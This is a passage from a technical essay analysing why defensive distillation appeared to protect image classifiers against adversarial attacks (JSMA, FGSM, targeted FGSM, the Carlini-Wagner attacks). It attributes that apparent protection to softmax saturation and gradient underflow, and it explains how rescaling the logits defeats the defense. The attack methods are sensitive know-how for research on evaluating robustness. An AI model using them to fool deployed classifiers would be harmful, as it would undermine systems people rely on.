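The MNIST value is suspiciously close to the limit of 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image, at which JSMA stopped. Papernot and colleagues do not state what value they recorded for an image if JSMA failed on all nine targets, but their other figures allow a rough check.

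At T = 20 on MNIST, JSMA reached 1.34% of its targets. If that rate holds for the whole test set, then at most 9 × 1.34%, or about 12%, of the images can have had even one successful attempt. Suppose first that Papernot and colleagues left the failures out. The average would then describe at most an eighth of the images, and in those JSMA would have needed about 108 of its 112 permitted pixels on average, so that nearly every success came in the last few steps. Now suppose that they recorded each failure as 112 pixels. With 88% of the images at 112, the successful ones would need an average of about 80 pixels to bring the overall figure to 108. This is much more plausible, and it agrees with how they had handled failures in the first test of JSMA, where the average over all attempts counted each failed one at the limit. (The CIFAR-10 figures fit either assumption.)

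If failures did count as 112 pixels, no MNIST network could score above 14.29%, however robust it was, and no defense could improve on the undefended 1.55% by more than about 820%. The reported gain of 790% is close to that maximum. With a limit of 50 pixels, the same distilled network could have shown a gain of only about 310%, and with a limit of 200 it might have shown one larger than 790%. The reported gain therefore depends on where Papernot and colleagues chose to stop the attack, and it mostly repeats the finding that JSMA seldom succeeded.

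The average also does not bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A failed attempt sets no minimum distance, so the 112 recorded for it is not a measurement of it. An average made up mostly of such entries cannot show that adversarial examples have moved further away. Even Carlini and Wagner, in their first critique of the defense, repeated the result as an increase in the pixels "required to change the classification" from 2% to 14%.

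### What the attacker was allowed to know

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the trained network or a close copy of it, but they reported no attack designed to defeat the defense. They evaluated the defense using JSMA with fixed settings and varied only the dataset and how they trained the network.

This test was narrower than their assumptions required. An attacker who has the network's weights can read the logits as well as the probabilities, change the rule for choosing pixels, or use a method other than JSMA. Papernot and colleagues left other attacks and other measures of distance, such as L2, to future work. They also noted that the defense applies only to classifiers with a softmax output, since it needs both the probabilities and the temperature. Even so, they concluded that the work "lays out a new foundation for securing systems based on deep learning". In July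 2016, Papernot and McDaniel added a test against FGSM, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount.

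## Why the attack's gradients failed on distilled networks

Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients of their distilled networks as a sign that the networks had become smoother. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner gave a more mundane explanation: training at a high temperature enlarges the logits so much that they saturate the softmax when it runs at T = 1. In August they refined this, arguing that JSMA-F and JSMA-Z fail on distilled networks for different reasons. Their explanation for JSMA-F holds up well, but the one for JSMA-Z has a gap.

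### Why the logits grow

The loss during training at temperature T depends only on Z/T. Suppose an ordinary three-class network, trained at T = 1, produces the logits 5, 0 and −3 for an image of the first class. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.993, and the loss on this image is 0.007. With the same logits at T = 100, the inputs to the softmax are 0.05, 0 and −0.03, so the correct class gets a probability of only 0.35 and the loss is 1.06. Training reduces the loss by enlarging the logits, and the loss returns to 0.007 when they reach 500, 0 and −300.

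The distilled network learns to imitate the first network at the same temperature, so it ends up with large logits too. When the defender sets T to 1 for deployment, the softmax no longer scales those logits down.

Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of the logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. The mean was 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4) for the undistilled network and 482 (standard deviation 457) for one distilled at T = 100, an increase by a factor of 83. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found less growth in a network that distinguished only two of the ten digits. Distillation at T = 30 made its logits roughly 15 times as large.

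So "T times larger" is only a rough rule. The logits probably fall short partly because the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit contains a factor of 1/T, though neither paper discusses this. At T = 100, that factor makes the gradient about a hundredth as large as at T = 1, while the logits must be a hundred times larger to give the same probabilities.

(The two norms may really be averages per logit. If ten absolute values add up to 5.8, the leading logit is at most 5.8 above the next one, and the top probability can't be much more than 97%. Papernot and colleagues reported confidence near 99% on MNIST. The ratio of 83 is the same either way.)

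### What logit growth does to the soft labels

The growth of the logits also weakens the original case for the defense, though this is an inference that Carlini and Wagner do not make. Hinton and colleagues raised a network's temperature after training it, which softened its probabilities. Defensive distillation trains the first network at the high temperature from the start, so its logits grow to compensate and most of the softening disappears. If the logits grow 83-fold at T = 100, the labels are about as soft as those of an ordinary network at T = 1.2. If they grow 15-fold at T = 30, the equivalent is T = 2.

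If that is right, the second round of training should be almost unnecessary, and Katzir and Elovici found that it was. They trained a single network at a high temperature on the ordinary labels, then set T to 1 and used it without training a second network. They report that its accuracy and resistance to attack were on par with those of the full procedure on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they give no figures. Together with JSMA's success against the networks distilled at T = 1, this suggests that the apparent protection came from changing the temperature between training and deployment.

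One measurement in the original evaluation seems to contradict this. Papernot and colleagues found that the average top probability on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.72 at T = 1 to 0.11 at T = 40. If the networks' logits had grown with T, their confidence would have been about the same at both temperatures.

But these averages also fit badly with the same paper's gradients, most of which were below 10⁻⁴⁰ at T = 100. Gradients that small require the leading logit to be roughly 90 above every other. With that lead, the top probability at T = 100 is at least 0.21, but the averages have leveled off near 0.10 by then. The most likely explanation is that the averages come from a single network, trained once, with its probabilities computed at several temperatures. The paper's singular phrase "the CIFAR10 DNN" is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

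### What saturation does to the gradients

The effect of large logits on the gradients follows from the softmax formula. At T = 1, the logarithm of the target class's probability is

log F_t = z_t − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating with respect to a pixel x gives ∂z_t/∂x − Σⱼ Fⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so multiplying by F_t gives the derivative of the probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, both terms fit under one sum:

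∂F_t/∂x = F_t Σⱼ Fⱼ (∂z_t/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x).

This is Papernot and colleagues' formula with T set to 1. The term for j = t is zero, so every remaining term contains the product of two different classes' probabilities. If one class has a probability of almost 1, at least one probability in each product is almost 0. The derivatives of all the probabilities are therefore tiny, whatever the derivatives of the logits are.

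For logits of 5, 0 and −3, the second class has a probability of 0.0067, which a computer handles easily. For logits of 500, 0 and −300, its probability is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format that both research groups used is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the probability as exactly 0, and any derivative that contains it as a factor is also 0. Carlini and Wagner report that this happened in most cases on their distilled network.

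In 32-bit arithmetic, a class's probability underflows to zero once its logit is about 104 below the largest one. The 64-bit format can store numbers down to about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, which includes e⁻⁵⁰⁰ but not the third class's e⁻⁸⁰⁰. An attacker could therefore have recovered some of the lost gradients by switching to 64-bit arithmetic, so the zeros have little to do with where the adversarial examples are.

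If distillation makes every logit 100 times as large for every image, it also makes every derivative of a logit 100 times as large. The distilled network's logits are therefore more sensitive to the input than the undistilled network's, and the network looks smooth only after the softmax flattens the result.

### Why JSMA-F found no pixels to change

The probabilities sum to 1, so in JSMA-F, β = −α for every pair of pixels. The attack therefore accepts a pair if α is positive and gives that pair the score α².

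On a saturated network, one class s has almost all the probability, and the formula reduces to

∂F_t/∂x ≈ F_t (∂z_t/∂x − ∂z_s/∂x).

The factor F_t may be tiny, but it is the same for every pixel, so the ranking of pixels depends only on the expression in brackets, which is the rate at which the target's logit gains on the leader's. This rate is a very good criterion for an attacker, because the target class wins exactly when its logit has overtaken the leader's and no third class has a higher one. In exact arithmetic, then, saturation would leave the ranking intact. Carlini and Wagner do not make this point, but it follows directly from the formula.

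For example, suppose the target is the second class in the network with logits 5, 0 and −3, and brightening pixel p raises the target's logit at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the first class's at a rate of 0.2. For pixel q, both rates are 0.1. Neither pixel affects the third class. In the enlarged network, all the logits and rates are 100 times as large.

| Network | ∂F_t/∂x for p | ∂F_t/∂x for q | Ratio |
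|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 5, 0, −3 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 | 2.5 |
| Logits 500, 0, −300, exact arithmetic | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹⁶ | 2.5 |
| Logits 500, 0, −300, 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | 0 | none |

Pixel p is 2.5 times as useful as q in both networks. The attack loses this information only when the computer rounds both gradients to zero. Then no pair of pixels satisfies α > 0, and JSMA-F either stops or changes arbitrary pixels, depending on how the programmer handled ties.

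The score reaches zero sooner than the probabilities do because it is a product of two tiny numbers. If the attack also computes α² in 32 bits, the score underflows when the target's logit is about 52 below the largest logit, which is half the gap at which the probability itself underflows. If logit gaps grow by the full factor of T, the defense should start to work at roughly T = 2 for a target with a gap of 26 in an ordinary network, T = 5 for a gap of 10, and T = 10 for a gap of 5.

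The results in the original evaluation match this pattern, with most of the drop in the attack's success rate on MNIST coming between T = 2 and T = 10. The slower decline on CIFAR-10 also fits, because the ordinary network was less confident there and its logits were presumably closer together. Nobody seems to have compared the success rates with the logits image by image, so the agreement is only suggestive.

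### Targeted losses and a rival explanation

Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which searches for a small change to the input that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −log F_t, for the target class. They say the gradient of this loss also rounds to zero on a distilled network, so the search makes no progress and stops.

Katzir and Elovici reach a different result. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i is Fᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the rest. An untargeted attack uses the correct label and tries to increase the loss. On a saturated network, F is almost 1 for the correct class, so the derivative is about 1 − 1 = 0 and the attack has almost no gradient to follow. A targeted attack uses the target's label and tries to reduce the loss. The target's probability is almost 0, so the derivative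 for its logit is about 0 − 1 = −1, the largest possible magnitude. In their experiments at T = 30, a targeted version of FGSM fooled the two-class distilled network, while the untargeted version mostly failed.

Both papers can be right, because the result depends on how the program does the calculation. A program that first computes F_t gets 0, and the logarithm of 0 has no usable gradient. If it instead simplifies log F_t algebraically before putting in any numbers, the factor F_t cancels and the derivative is close to −1. The same network on the same image thus has either no gradient or a strong one. (Neither paper draws this comparison, and Carlini and Wagner don't describe their code for this attack closely enough to confirm it.)

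JSMA is a targeted attack, so Katzir and Elovici had to explain why it failed on their distilled network when other targeted attacks succeeded. They describe it as half targeted and half untargeted. On their account, one pixel of each pair is meant to raise the target class's score and the other to lower the correct class's score. Distillation removes the gradient for lowering the correct class's score, so the attack can't complete a pair.

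They are right that JSMA-F stops because it finds no usable pair of pixels, and that its reliance on the softmax output is the cause, but the division into halves doesn't fit the attack. JSMA sums the effect on the target's probability over both pixels (α), and does the same for the other classes' probabilities (β). It uses derivatives of the probabilities, not of a loss. The derivative of the target's probability contains the factor F_t, so it vanishes along with the rest. Since β = −α, one half cannot fail while the other still works.

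### The separate explanation for JSMA-Z

JSMA-Z takes its derivatives from the logits, before the softmax, so saturation does not affect them. Carlini and Wagner say it still fails on distilled networks because it gives every logit equal weight, even though most of them have no influence on the outcome.

JSMA-Z treats a rise in the lowest logit from −100 to −90 the same as a fall in the highest from 10 to 0, although the first leaves that class's probability practically zero and the second may change the probabilities completely. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15. The attack rejects the pixel because the other classes' logits would rise in total, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the predicted class. In their July paper, they said the attack would reject a pixel merely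 because some irrelevant logit would rise from −40 to −20.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) described the same flaw in ordinary networks in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*. In their example, the first three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, all the others have 0, and the attacker wants the network to choose the second class. Only the first class is more probable than the target, but JSMA-Z still looks for pixels that also lower the logits of classes whose probabilities are already 0.

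Combey and colleagues propose multiplying each rival class's derivative by that class's probability before summing. Suppose Carlini and Wagner's pixel also lowers the leading logit by 4 and leaves the remaining classes unchanged. The ordinary sum for the rivals is 15 − 4 = 11, so JSMA-Z rejects the pixel. In a saturated network the weighted sum is about 0 × 15 − 1 × 4 = −4, so the weighted attack accepts it. They report that the weighted attack is faster than JSMA and changes fewer pixels on average.

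Judging by its formula, the weighted version should not be harmed by underflow either. Rounding an irrelevant class's probability to 0 does no harm, because the weight is meant to remove that class's influence. The leader's weight is 1, and the derivative of the target's logit is not weighted.

The flaw also exists in undistilled networks, yet JSMA-Z succeeds on them almost every time, which Carlini and Wagner call perhaps surprising. They argue that the attack fails on distilled networks because distillation makes the logits T times larger, which magnifies the flaw.

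### Larger logits alone cannot stop JSMA-Z

Suppose distillation only multiplied every logit by a positive constant c, the same for every image. For each pair of pixels, α would become cα and β would become cβ. Neither would change sign, so the same pairs would qualify. Each score −αβ would be multiplied by c², so the same pair would still have the highest score.

The attack changes that pair and repeats the calculation on the new image, where the same reasoning applies. It also stops at the same point on both networks, because the largest logit is still the largest after multiplication. JSMA-Z would therefore change the same pixels in the same order on both networks, and succeed on one whenever it succeeded on the other. If a pixel raises the target by 10 and an irrelevant class by 15, multiplying the logits by 100 would turn those increases into 1,000 and 1,500, but the attack would reject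 the pixel in either case.

This argument, which none of the papers makes, rules out scale as the cause if JSMA-Z fails on distilled networks. It does not show that JSMA-Z works on them. JSMA-Z could still fail, because training at T = 100 does not produce an exact multiple of the ordinary network, and the relative sizes of the derivatives may change. Carlini and Wagner's explanation requires the derivatives of the irrelevant classes to grow more than those of the leader and the target, and their measurement of the overall size of the logits does not test that.

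JSMA-Z could also go wrong because it is sensitive to changes shared by all ten logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so the training loss does not depend on it, but JSMA-Z does. Suppose that a pair of pixels raises the target's logit by 3, lowers the leader's by 3 and leaves the other eight alone. Then α = 3 and β = −3, and the pair qualifies. If the pair also raised all ten logits by 1, it would have the same effect on the probabilities, but α would be 4 and β would be −2 + 8 = 6, so the attack would reject it. A distilled network with more of this shared change, relative to the differences between its logits, would be harder for JSMA-Z to attack. It is an open question whether distilled networks have more of it.

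There is little evidence that JSMA-Z fails on distilled networks. In July, Carlini and Wagner wrote that the attack they had described, which was the logit version, fails "spectacularly" on the distilled network, but they gave no success rate. In August they stated that all previous attacks fail, again without a figure for JSMA-Z. They also reran JSMA at different temperatures and saw its success rate fall rapidly, but they did not say which version they had used. The 0.45% success rate in the original evaluation is for JSMA-F. Wiyatno and Xu did measure JSMA-Z on distilled networks, but these had been distilled at T = 1, where the logits would not be expected to grow.

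Katzir and Elovici do not say which version of JSMA they ran, and they give no figures for it. Their network had only two classes, so the mechanism that Carlini and Wagner propose for JSMA-Z, interference from irrelevant classes, cannot explain why JSMA failed there.

The missing experiment would take little work. Someone would have to train networks at T = 1 and T = 100, run JSMA-Z on both and count the pixels it changes. Dividing the logits by T, which restores the gradients that JSMA-F uses, would make no difference to JSMA-Z, because multiplying all the logits by the same constant doesn't affect which pixels it chooses.

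### The test temperature does not change the predictions

The main argument against the defense concerns its last step, returning the temperature from T to 1, and doesn't depend on how JSMA-Z behaves. Carlini and Wagner point out that a softmax at temperature T gives the same output as an ordinary softmax on logits divided by T. Dividing by T keeps the classes in the same order, so the finished network makes the same predictions at both temperatures and has the same adversarial examples. But the gradients of the probabilities are of ordinary size at T = 100 and mostly zero at T = 1. Returning to T = 1 therefore hides the gradients from JSMA-F but cannot make the network more robust.

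Papernot and colleagues wrote that lowering the temperature makes the probabilities more discrete "without changing the relative ordering of classes", and they took this as a reason to expect the learned insensitivity to last. But if the predicted classes stay the same when T goes back to 1, then a fall in the attack's success rate that depends on T being 1 is not evidence that the predictions are harder to change.

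Multiplying the weights and constants of an ordinary trained network's logit layer by 100 would produce the same effect without distillation. The network would keep the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples, but its softmax would saturate, most of its gradients would underflow, and JSMA-F would stop finding pixels to change. By the standards of the November 2015 evaluation, the network would be far more robust. This thought experiment is not a reported result, but each part of it follows from the formulas above.

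A distilled network comes from a different training run than the undistilled one, and that run might have moved the boundaries between classes further from the images. Testing this requires an attack that still works when the softmax is saturated.

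## The repaired saliency attack and the authors' new test, July 2016

A saturated softmax stops JSMA-F, so the natural repair is to undo the saturation. Carlini and Wagner did this with a modified JSMA in a short paper of 14 July 2016. Papernot and McDaniel reported in a note dated 19 July that distilled networks also resist FGSM, but they did not mention the modified attack.

### Three changes to JSMA

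Carlini and Wagner started from the published version of JSMA, which uses logits, and changed three things:

1. The attack takes gradients of the class probabilities instead of the logits.
2. It divides the logits by the training temperature before the softmax, so the probabilities are F̂(x) = softmax(Z(x)/T).
3. It scores single pixels by α − β instead of scoring pairs by −αβ.

The division is the main part of the repair. In the enlarged three-class network of the previous section, dividing by 100 turns logits of 500, 0 and −300 into 5, 0 and −3, and it also divides the logits' derivatives by 100. The attack then computes 0.0033 for pixel p and 0.0013 for pixel q, the same values as on the ordinary network. Without the division, 32-bit arithmetic had given 0 for both.

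The attacker makes this change only in a private copy. Temperature doesn't affect the predicted class, so an image that fools the copy also fools the deployed network. The attacker doesn't need to know T, since anyone with the weights can pick a divisor that brings the logits down to an ordinary size.

For a pixel p and target class t, the new score is

2 ∂F̂(x)ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂(x)ⱼ/∂xₚ,

where the sum runs over all ten classes. Carlini and Wagner leave it in this form, but it simplifies further. The derivatives of the ten probabilities sum to 0, so the second term disappears. The score is twice the derivative of the target's probability, and the attack simply picks the pixel that raises this probability fastest.

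The old product rule would usually pick the same pixel, because with probabilities its score is α², which ranks the pixels with positive α in the same order as 2α. Carlini and Wagner say that subtracting gave slightly better accuracy than multiplying, but a better ranking can't be the reason. The gain may come from α² underflowing when α does not, or from the lack of sign conditions in their formula, which lets the attack continue even when changing any remaining pixel would lower the target's probability.

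Papernot and colleagues had already used probabilities in their evaluation, so the division by T is the only change from their attack that matters much.

### Results on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner trained their own networks with the same nine-layer architecture and a slightly smaller learning rate, which converged faster. The undistilled network classified 99.4% of images correctly, and the one distilled at T = 100 classified 99.1% correctly. They chose T = 100 because the original evaluation had found that temperature the hardest to attack, and they report that the attack also works at every other temperature from 1 to 100. They released the code for training both networks and attacking the distilled one on a web page, *Defensive Distillation Attack Code*.

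At T = 100, the attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The paper gives this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but MNIST images have 784 pixels, which makes it 4.6%. The original evaluation had put JSMA's success rate at this temperature at 0.45%. If the earlier estimate for T = 20, that adversarial examples were about 108 pixels away, also applies at T = 100, the new results contradict it.

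The same attack succeeded against the undistilled network 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that the distilled network is no more secure than a standard one. The distilled network appeared easier to attack, but they warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had changed the attack to increase its success against distilled networks.

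Their caution is justified. On the undistilled network T is 1, so dividing by T changes nothing, and the attack is close to a version of JSMA-F that chooses one pixel at a time. Even an ordinary network is somewhat saturated when it is 99% confident, so dividing its logits by 2 or 5 might have helped there too, but they do not report trying it.

A rough alternative is to compare each kind of network under an attack that suits it. On an undefended MNIST network, the logit version of JSMA had reached 97.10% of its targets and changed about 32 pixels when it succeeded, close to the modified attack's results on the distilled network. The four-pixel difference means little because the networks and images differed, but the comparison shows nothing like the ninefold gain in robustness that the original evaluation reported.

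The repair may not always be necessary. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation, the alternative that Papernot and colleagues had rejected, and compared it with distillation at T = 50. They generated their JSMA examples with CleverHans and mention no modification to the attack. Allowed to change up to 25% of the pixels (196), the attack made the distilled network misclassify every example they show, with a 0 and a 1 each classified as every other digit. They do not say whether the attack used logits or probabilities. If it used logits, this is some evidence that JSMA-Z works on distilled networks, though their pixel limit was far higher than the original 112.

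### The test with FGSM

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x)),

where L is the loss for the correct label and ε is the amount by which each pixel moves. Papernot and McDaniel set ε to 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white. They attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images, using the setup of the original evaluation. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images for the undistilled network, and the success rate fell as the temperature rose, to less than 1.5% at T = 100.

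The T = 100 network that Carlini and Wagner trained misclassified 0.9% of the test images without any attack. Papernot and McDaniel don't define success, but if they counted every misclassified image, most of their "successes" at T = 100 were probably images that the network would have misclassified anyway.

The result shows that JSMA's failure was not specific to its way of choosing pixels or to attacks that change only a few pixels. But it could not show that adversarial examples had moved further from the original inputs, because FGSM, like JSMA, depends on a gradient that passes through the saturated softmax, and both attacks fail when that gradient vanishes.

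FGSM's failure is informative because, unlike JSMA, FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative. A derivative of 10⁻³⁰ moves a pixel by the same 0.3 as a derivative of 1, so FGSM would have been as strong as before if distillation had only made the gradients small. But the sign of zero is zero, so a pixel with a derivative of exactly zero doesn't change. Comparing the images before and after the attack would have revealed the unchanged pixels.

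Ross and Doshi-Velez found that on MNIST and notMNIST, a similar collection of letters, the images FGSM made against their distilled network were usually identical to the originals, because the gradients had vanished. These images did not fool any of their other networks either. The distilled network lost its resistance when they gave it images that FGSM had altered using another network.

A high average gradient can hide the fact that most gradients vanish. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that, during training, the distilled network's gradients vanished for most images but were so large for the others that its average gradient was the highest of all the networks they compared. The large gradients may come from misclassified images. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit i is Fᵢ − yᵢ, so if a saturated network gives the correct class a probability of almost 0 instead of almost 1, the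 derivative for that class's logit is about −1.

Rounding can also distort the gradient before it vanishes. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads every other by roughly 17 to 20, depending on how many of the others are close. A program that computes Fᵢ − yᵢ directly then gets 0 for the correct class, but the other classes' probabilities don't round to 0 until the lead is about 104. Between those two thresholds, FGSM uses a gradient that accounts for raising the other logits but not for lowering the correct one. Some of the gradient's signs may therefore be wrong at moderate temperatures, even though the images do change.

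### Dividing by T did not rescue FGSM

Dividing the logits by T repaired JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner say in their August paper that it also repairs the older attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the same kind of loss as FGSM. But they report that distillation remained effective against FGSM even after the division, which should not have happened if vanishing gradients were the whole explanation. They write, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon", and give no success rate.

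The result is odd because, if distillation only multiplied an ordinary network's logits by T, dividing them by T would recover that network, and FGSM would work as well as it does without distillation. So if the observation is right, the distilled network must differ from an ordinary one in more than the scale of its logits.

Rescaling does help other attacks that use the signs of gradients. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied projected gradient descent (PGD), which in effect repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original. If the attack multiplies the logits by c, the main part of the gradient in their formula for an untargeted attack is proportional to c(1 − p), where p is the leading class's probability. This product vanishes when c is so large that p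 rounds to 1, and it is also small when c is too small. They derive the best value of c and recompute it at every step from the current logits.

On one defended CIFAR-10 network, rescaling the loss lowered accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 79.12% to 40.12%. An ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps lowered it to 39.77%, so the rescaled PGD attack was nearly as strong as the ensemble. For most of the other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested under the same L∞ limit, rescaling lowered accuracy by about two or three percentage points.

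PGD, the modified JSMA and the attack by Szegedy and colleagues all recompute the gradient as the image changes, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image. Experiments with a targeted version of FGSM count against one guess based on this difference, that distillation makes the gradient at the original image a poor predictor of what happens after a large step, even when division by T makes it large enough to measure.

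### Simple targeted attacks on distilled networks

The targeted gradient sign method (TGSM) computes the loss for a chosen wrong label and moves each pixel in the direction that lowers it:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇Lₜ(x)).

Ross and Doshi-Velez often used the next digit up as the target, such as 8 for an image of a 7. On all three datasets, the distilled network's gradients no longer vanished, and the network was about as vulnerable as the others. They did not need to divide the logits by T.

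Katzir and Elovici set out to explain why the choice of label makes such a difference. For each test image, they plotted the two logits of their two-class MNIST network before and after an attack. With distillation at T = 30, most images stayed on the correct side of the decision boundary after FGSM, repeated FGSM or JSMA, while TGSM, repeated TGSM and the C&W attack all pushed images across it. They report plots rather than success rates, so the contrast is clear but not quantified. They note that both versions of TGSM appeared before the C&W attacks and conclude that breaking distillation did not require a sophisticated attack.

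The explanation lies in how the loss depends on the logits. For a target class t, the cross-entropy loss is

Lₜ = −log Fₜ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − zₜ.

If s is the leading class, the program can take zₛ out of the sum to avoid very large exponentials:

Lₜ = zₛ − zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − zₛ).

On a saturated network, every exponential except the one for s is almost 0, so the last logarithm is almost 0. The loss is then approximately the leading logit minus the target's, and its gradient is ∇zₛ − ∇zₜ, which contains no tiny factor. This gradient does not vanish as long as the program does not compute Fₜ first.

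For the correct label, t = s, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the logarithm. The logarithm really is flat on a saturated network, so rearranging the formula can't give it a large gradient. The attacker has to scale down the logits or use a number format with a wider range.

The three-class example shows the contrast for pixel p, with the second class as the target:

| Network | Gradient of the loss for the correct label | Gradient of the loss for the target label |
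|---|---|---|
| Logits 5, 0, −3 | 0.0034 | −0.50 |
| Logits 500, 0, −300, exact arithmetic | 3.6 × 10⁻²¹⁶ | −50 |
| Logits 500, 0, −300, 32-bit arithmetic, stable formula | 0 | −50 |

Katzir and Elovici say that distillation typically increases the targeted gradient by several orders of magnitude. In this example, the derivative with respect to the target's logit changes only from −0.993 to −1. The hundredfold increase in the table comes from the logits' own derivatives, which grew along with the logits.

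### What the two-class experiment establishes

Katzir and Elovici were surprised that FGSM and TGSM gave different results, since with only two classes, an image that leaves one must enter the other. They were right to be surprised, because in exact arithmetic the two attacks produce the same image. Let d be the correct class's logit minus the other's. The gradient of the correct label's loss is −Fₜ∇d, and the gradient of the target's loss is Fₛ∇d. FGSM adds ε times the sign of the first gradient and TGSM subtracts ε times the sign of the second, so both change every pixel by −ε × sign(∇d).

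The two attacks can therefore differ only through rounding. When TGSM fools the distilled network, it uses the same image that FGSM would have found in exact arithmetic with the same ε. This makes the experiment better evidence than its authors claim for the view that the resistance to FGSM was an artifact of the number format.

It also undercuts their claim to have proved that distillation can completely protect a network against untargeted attacks. Their proof concerns the gradient of one loss. An attacker who would accept any wrong class can pick one and run a targeted attack, or try all nine in turn.

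Their broadest conclusion is that no defense can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, because these attacks use the same gradients as training. The journal version, *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), makes the same claim. But a derivative of −1 with respect to a logit does not by itself determine how far an image has to move, which also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the pixels. A network could learn to respond weakly to small changes and still have a useful training gradient.

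None of this fully resolves the puzzle about FGSM. TGSM also takes one step, and it worked on networks distilled at T = 50 and T = 30, so distillation doesn't always make the first gradient misleading. A difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. In their comparison of attacks, Carlini and Wagner used a targeted form of FGSM and counted an attempt as successful only if it reached the target. Even on their undistilled MNIST network, it reached a random target for just 42% of images with the best ε they found. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured accuracy, so a 7 that the attack was meant to turn into an 8 still counted as an error if the network classified it as a 3.

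## The Carlini-Wagner attacks, August 2016 to March 2017

The repaired JSMA still picks pixels greedily and switches each one fully on, so the 36 pixels it changed on the distilled MNIST network may be far more than necessary. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner published three attacks (the C&W attacks) that search directly for the smallest change, one each for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. In March 2017, they revised the paper for that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, using new networks, reporting new numbers and partly changing their explanation. Carlini's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, reprinted the revised analysis and its tables.

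### Replacing the class with a number

The attacker wants the smallest change δ for which the network assigns x + δ to the target class t. Gradient descent cannot work with the class itself, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and has no slope in between. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with an objective function f that is at most 0 exactly when the network outputs the target class, and they minimize

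D(x, x + δ) + c × f(x + δ),

where D is the distance and c is a positive constant. If c is too small, the search stays near the original image and never reaches the target. If c is too large, the search reaches the target but pays little attention to distance.

Szegedy and colleagues had already minimized a sum of this kind, using the cross-entropy loss as f. Carlini and Wagner's main innovation was to compare several choices of f.

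### Seven objectives compared

They tested seven objectives on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For each case they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent per value. With a random target, Carlini gives these results:

| Objective | Quantity to minimize | Average L2 distance | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy loss | 4.35 | 100 |
| f₂ | Strongest rival's probability minus the target's, never below 0 | 3.22 | 44 |
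| f₃ | A smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 | 44 |
| f₄ | Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55 |
| f₅ | Negative logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100 |
| f₆ | Strongest rival's logit minus the target's, never below 0 | 3.47 | 100 |
| f₇ | A smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 | 100 |

The averages cover successful attempts only, so the 3.22 for f₂ describes the easier half of the cases and doesn't make it the best objective. (The finished L2 attack has an average distance of 1.76 on MNIST, about the square root of the 3.47 for f₆, so the distances in this table may be squared.)

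Carlini and Wagner's table doesn't support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven objective functions. Cross-entropy always succeeded, though at distances about 25% above those of f₆, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on roughly half the targets. With the hardest target for each image, those three succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time.

### Why no single value of c suits a probability

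Carlini reports that on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the adversarial image. The average gradient of f₁ was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example.

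Suppose the target class's logit starts 13.9 below the highest logit, the gap closes at a steady rate, and the other classes are negligible. The slopes in the table are per unit of this gap.

| Part of the way | Target's logit minus the leader's | Target's probability | Slope of the probability | Slope of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −13.9 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000095 | 1 |
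| One quarter | −10.4 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| Half | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Three quarters | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0.029 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

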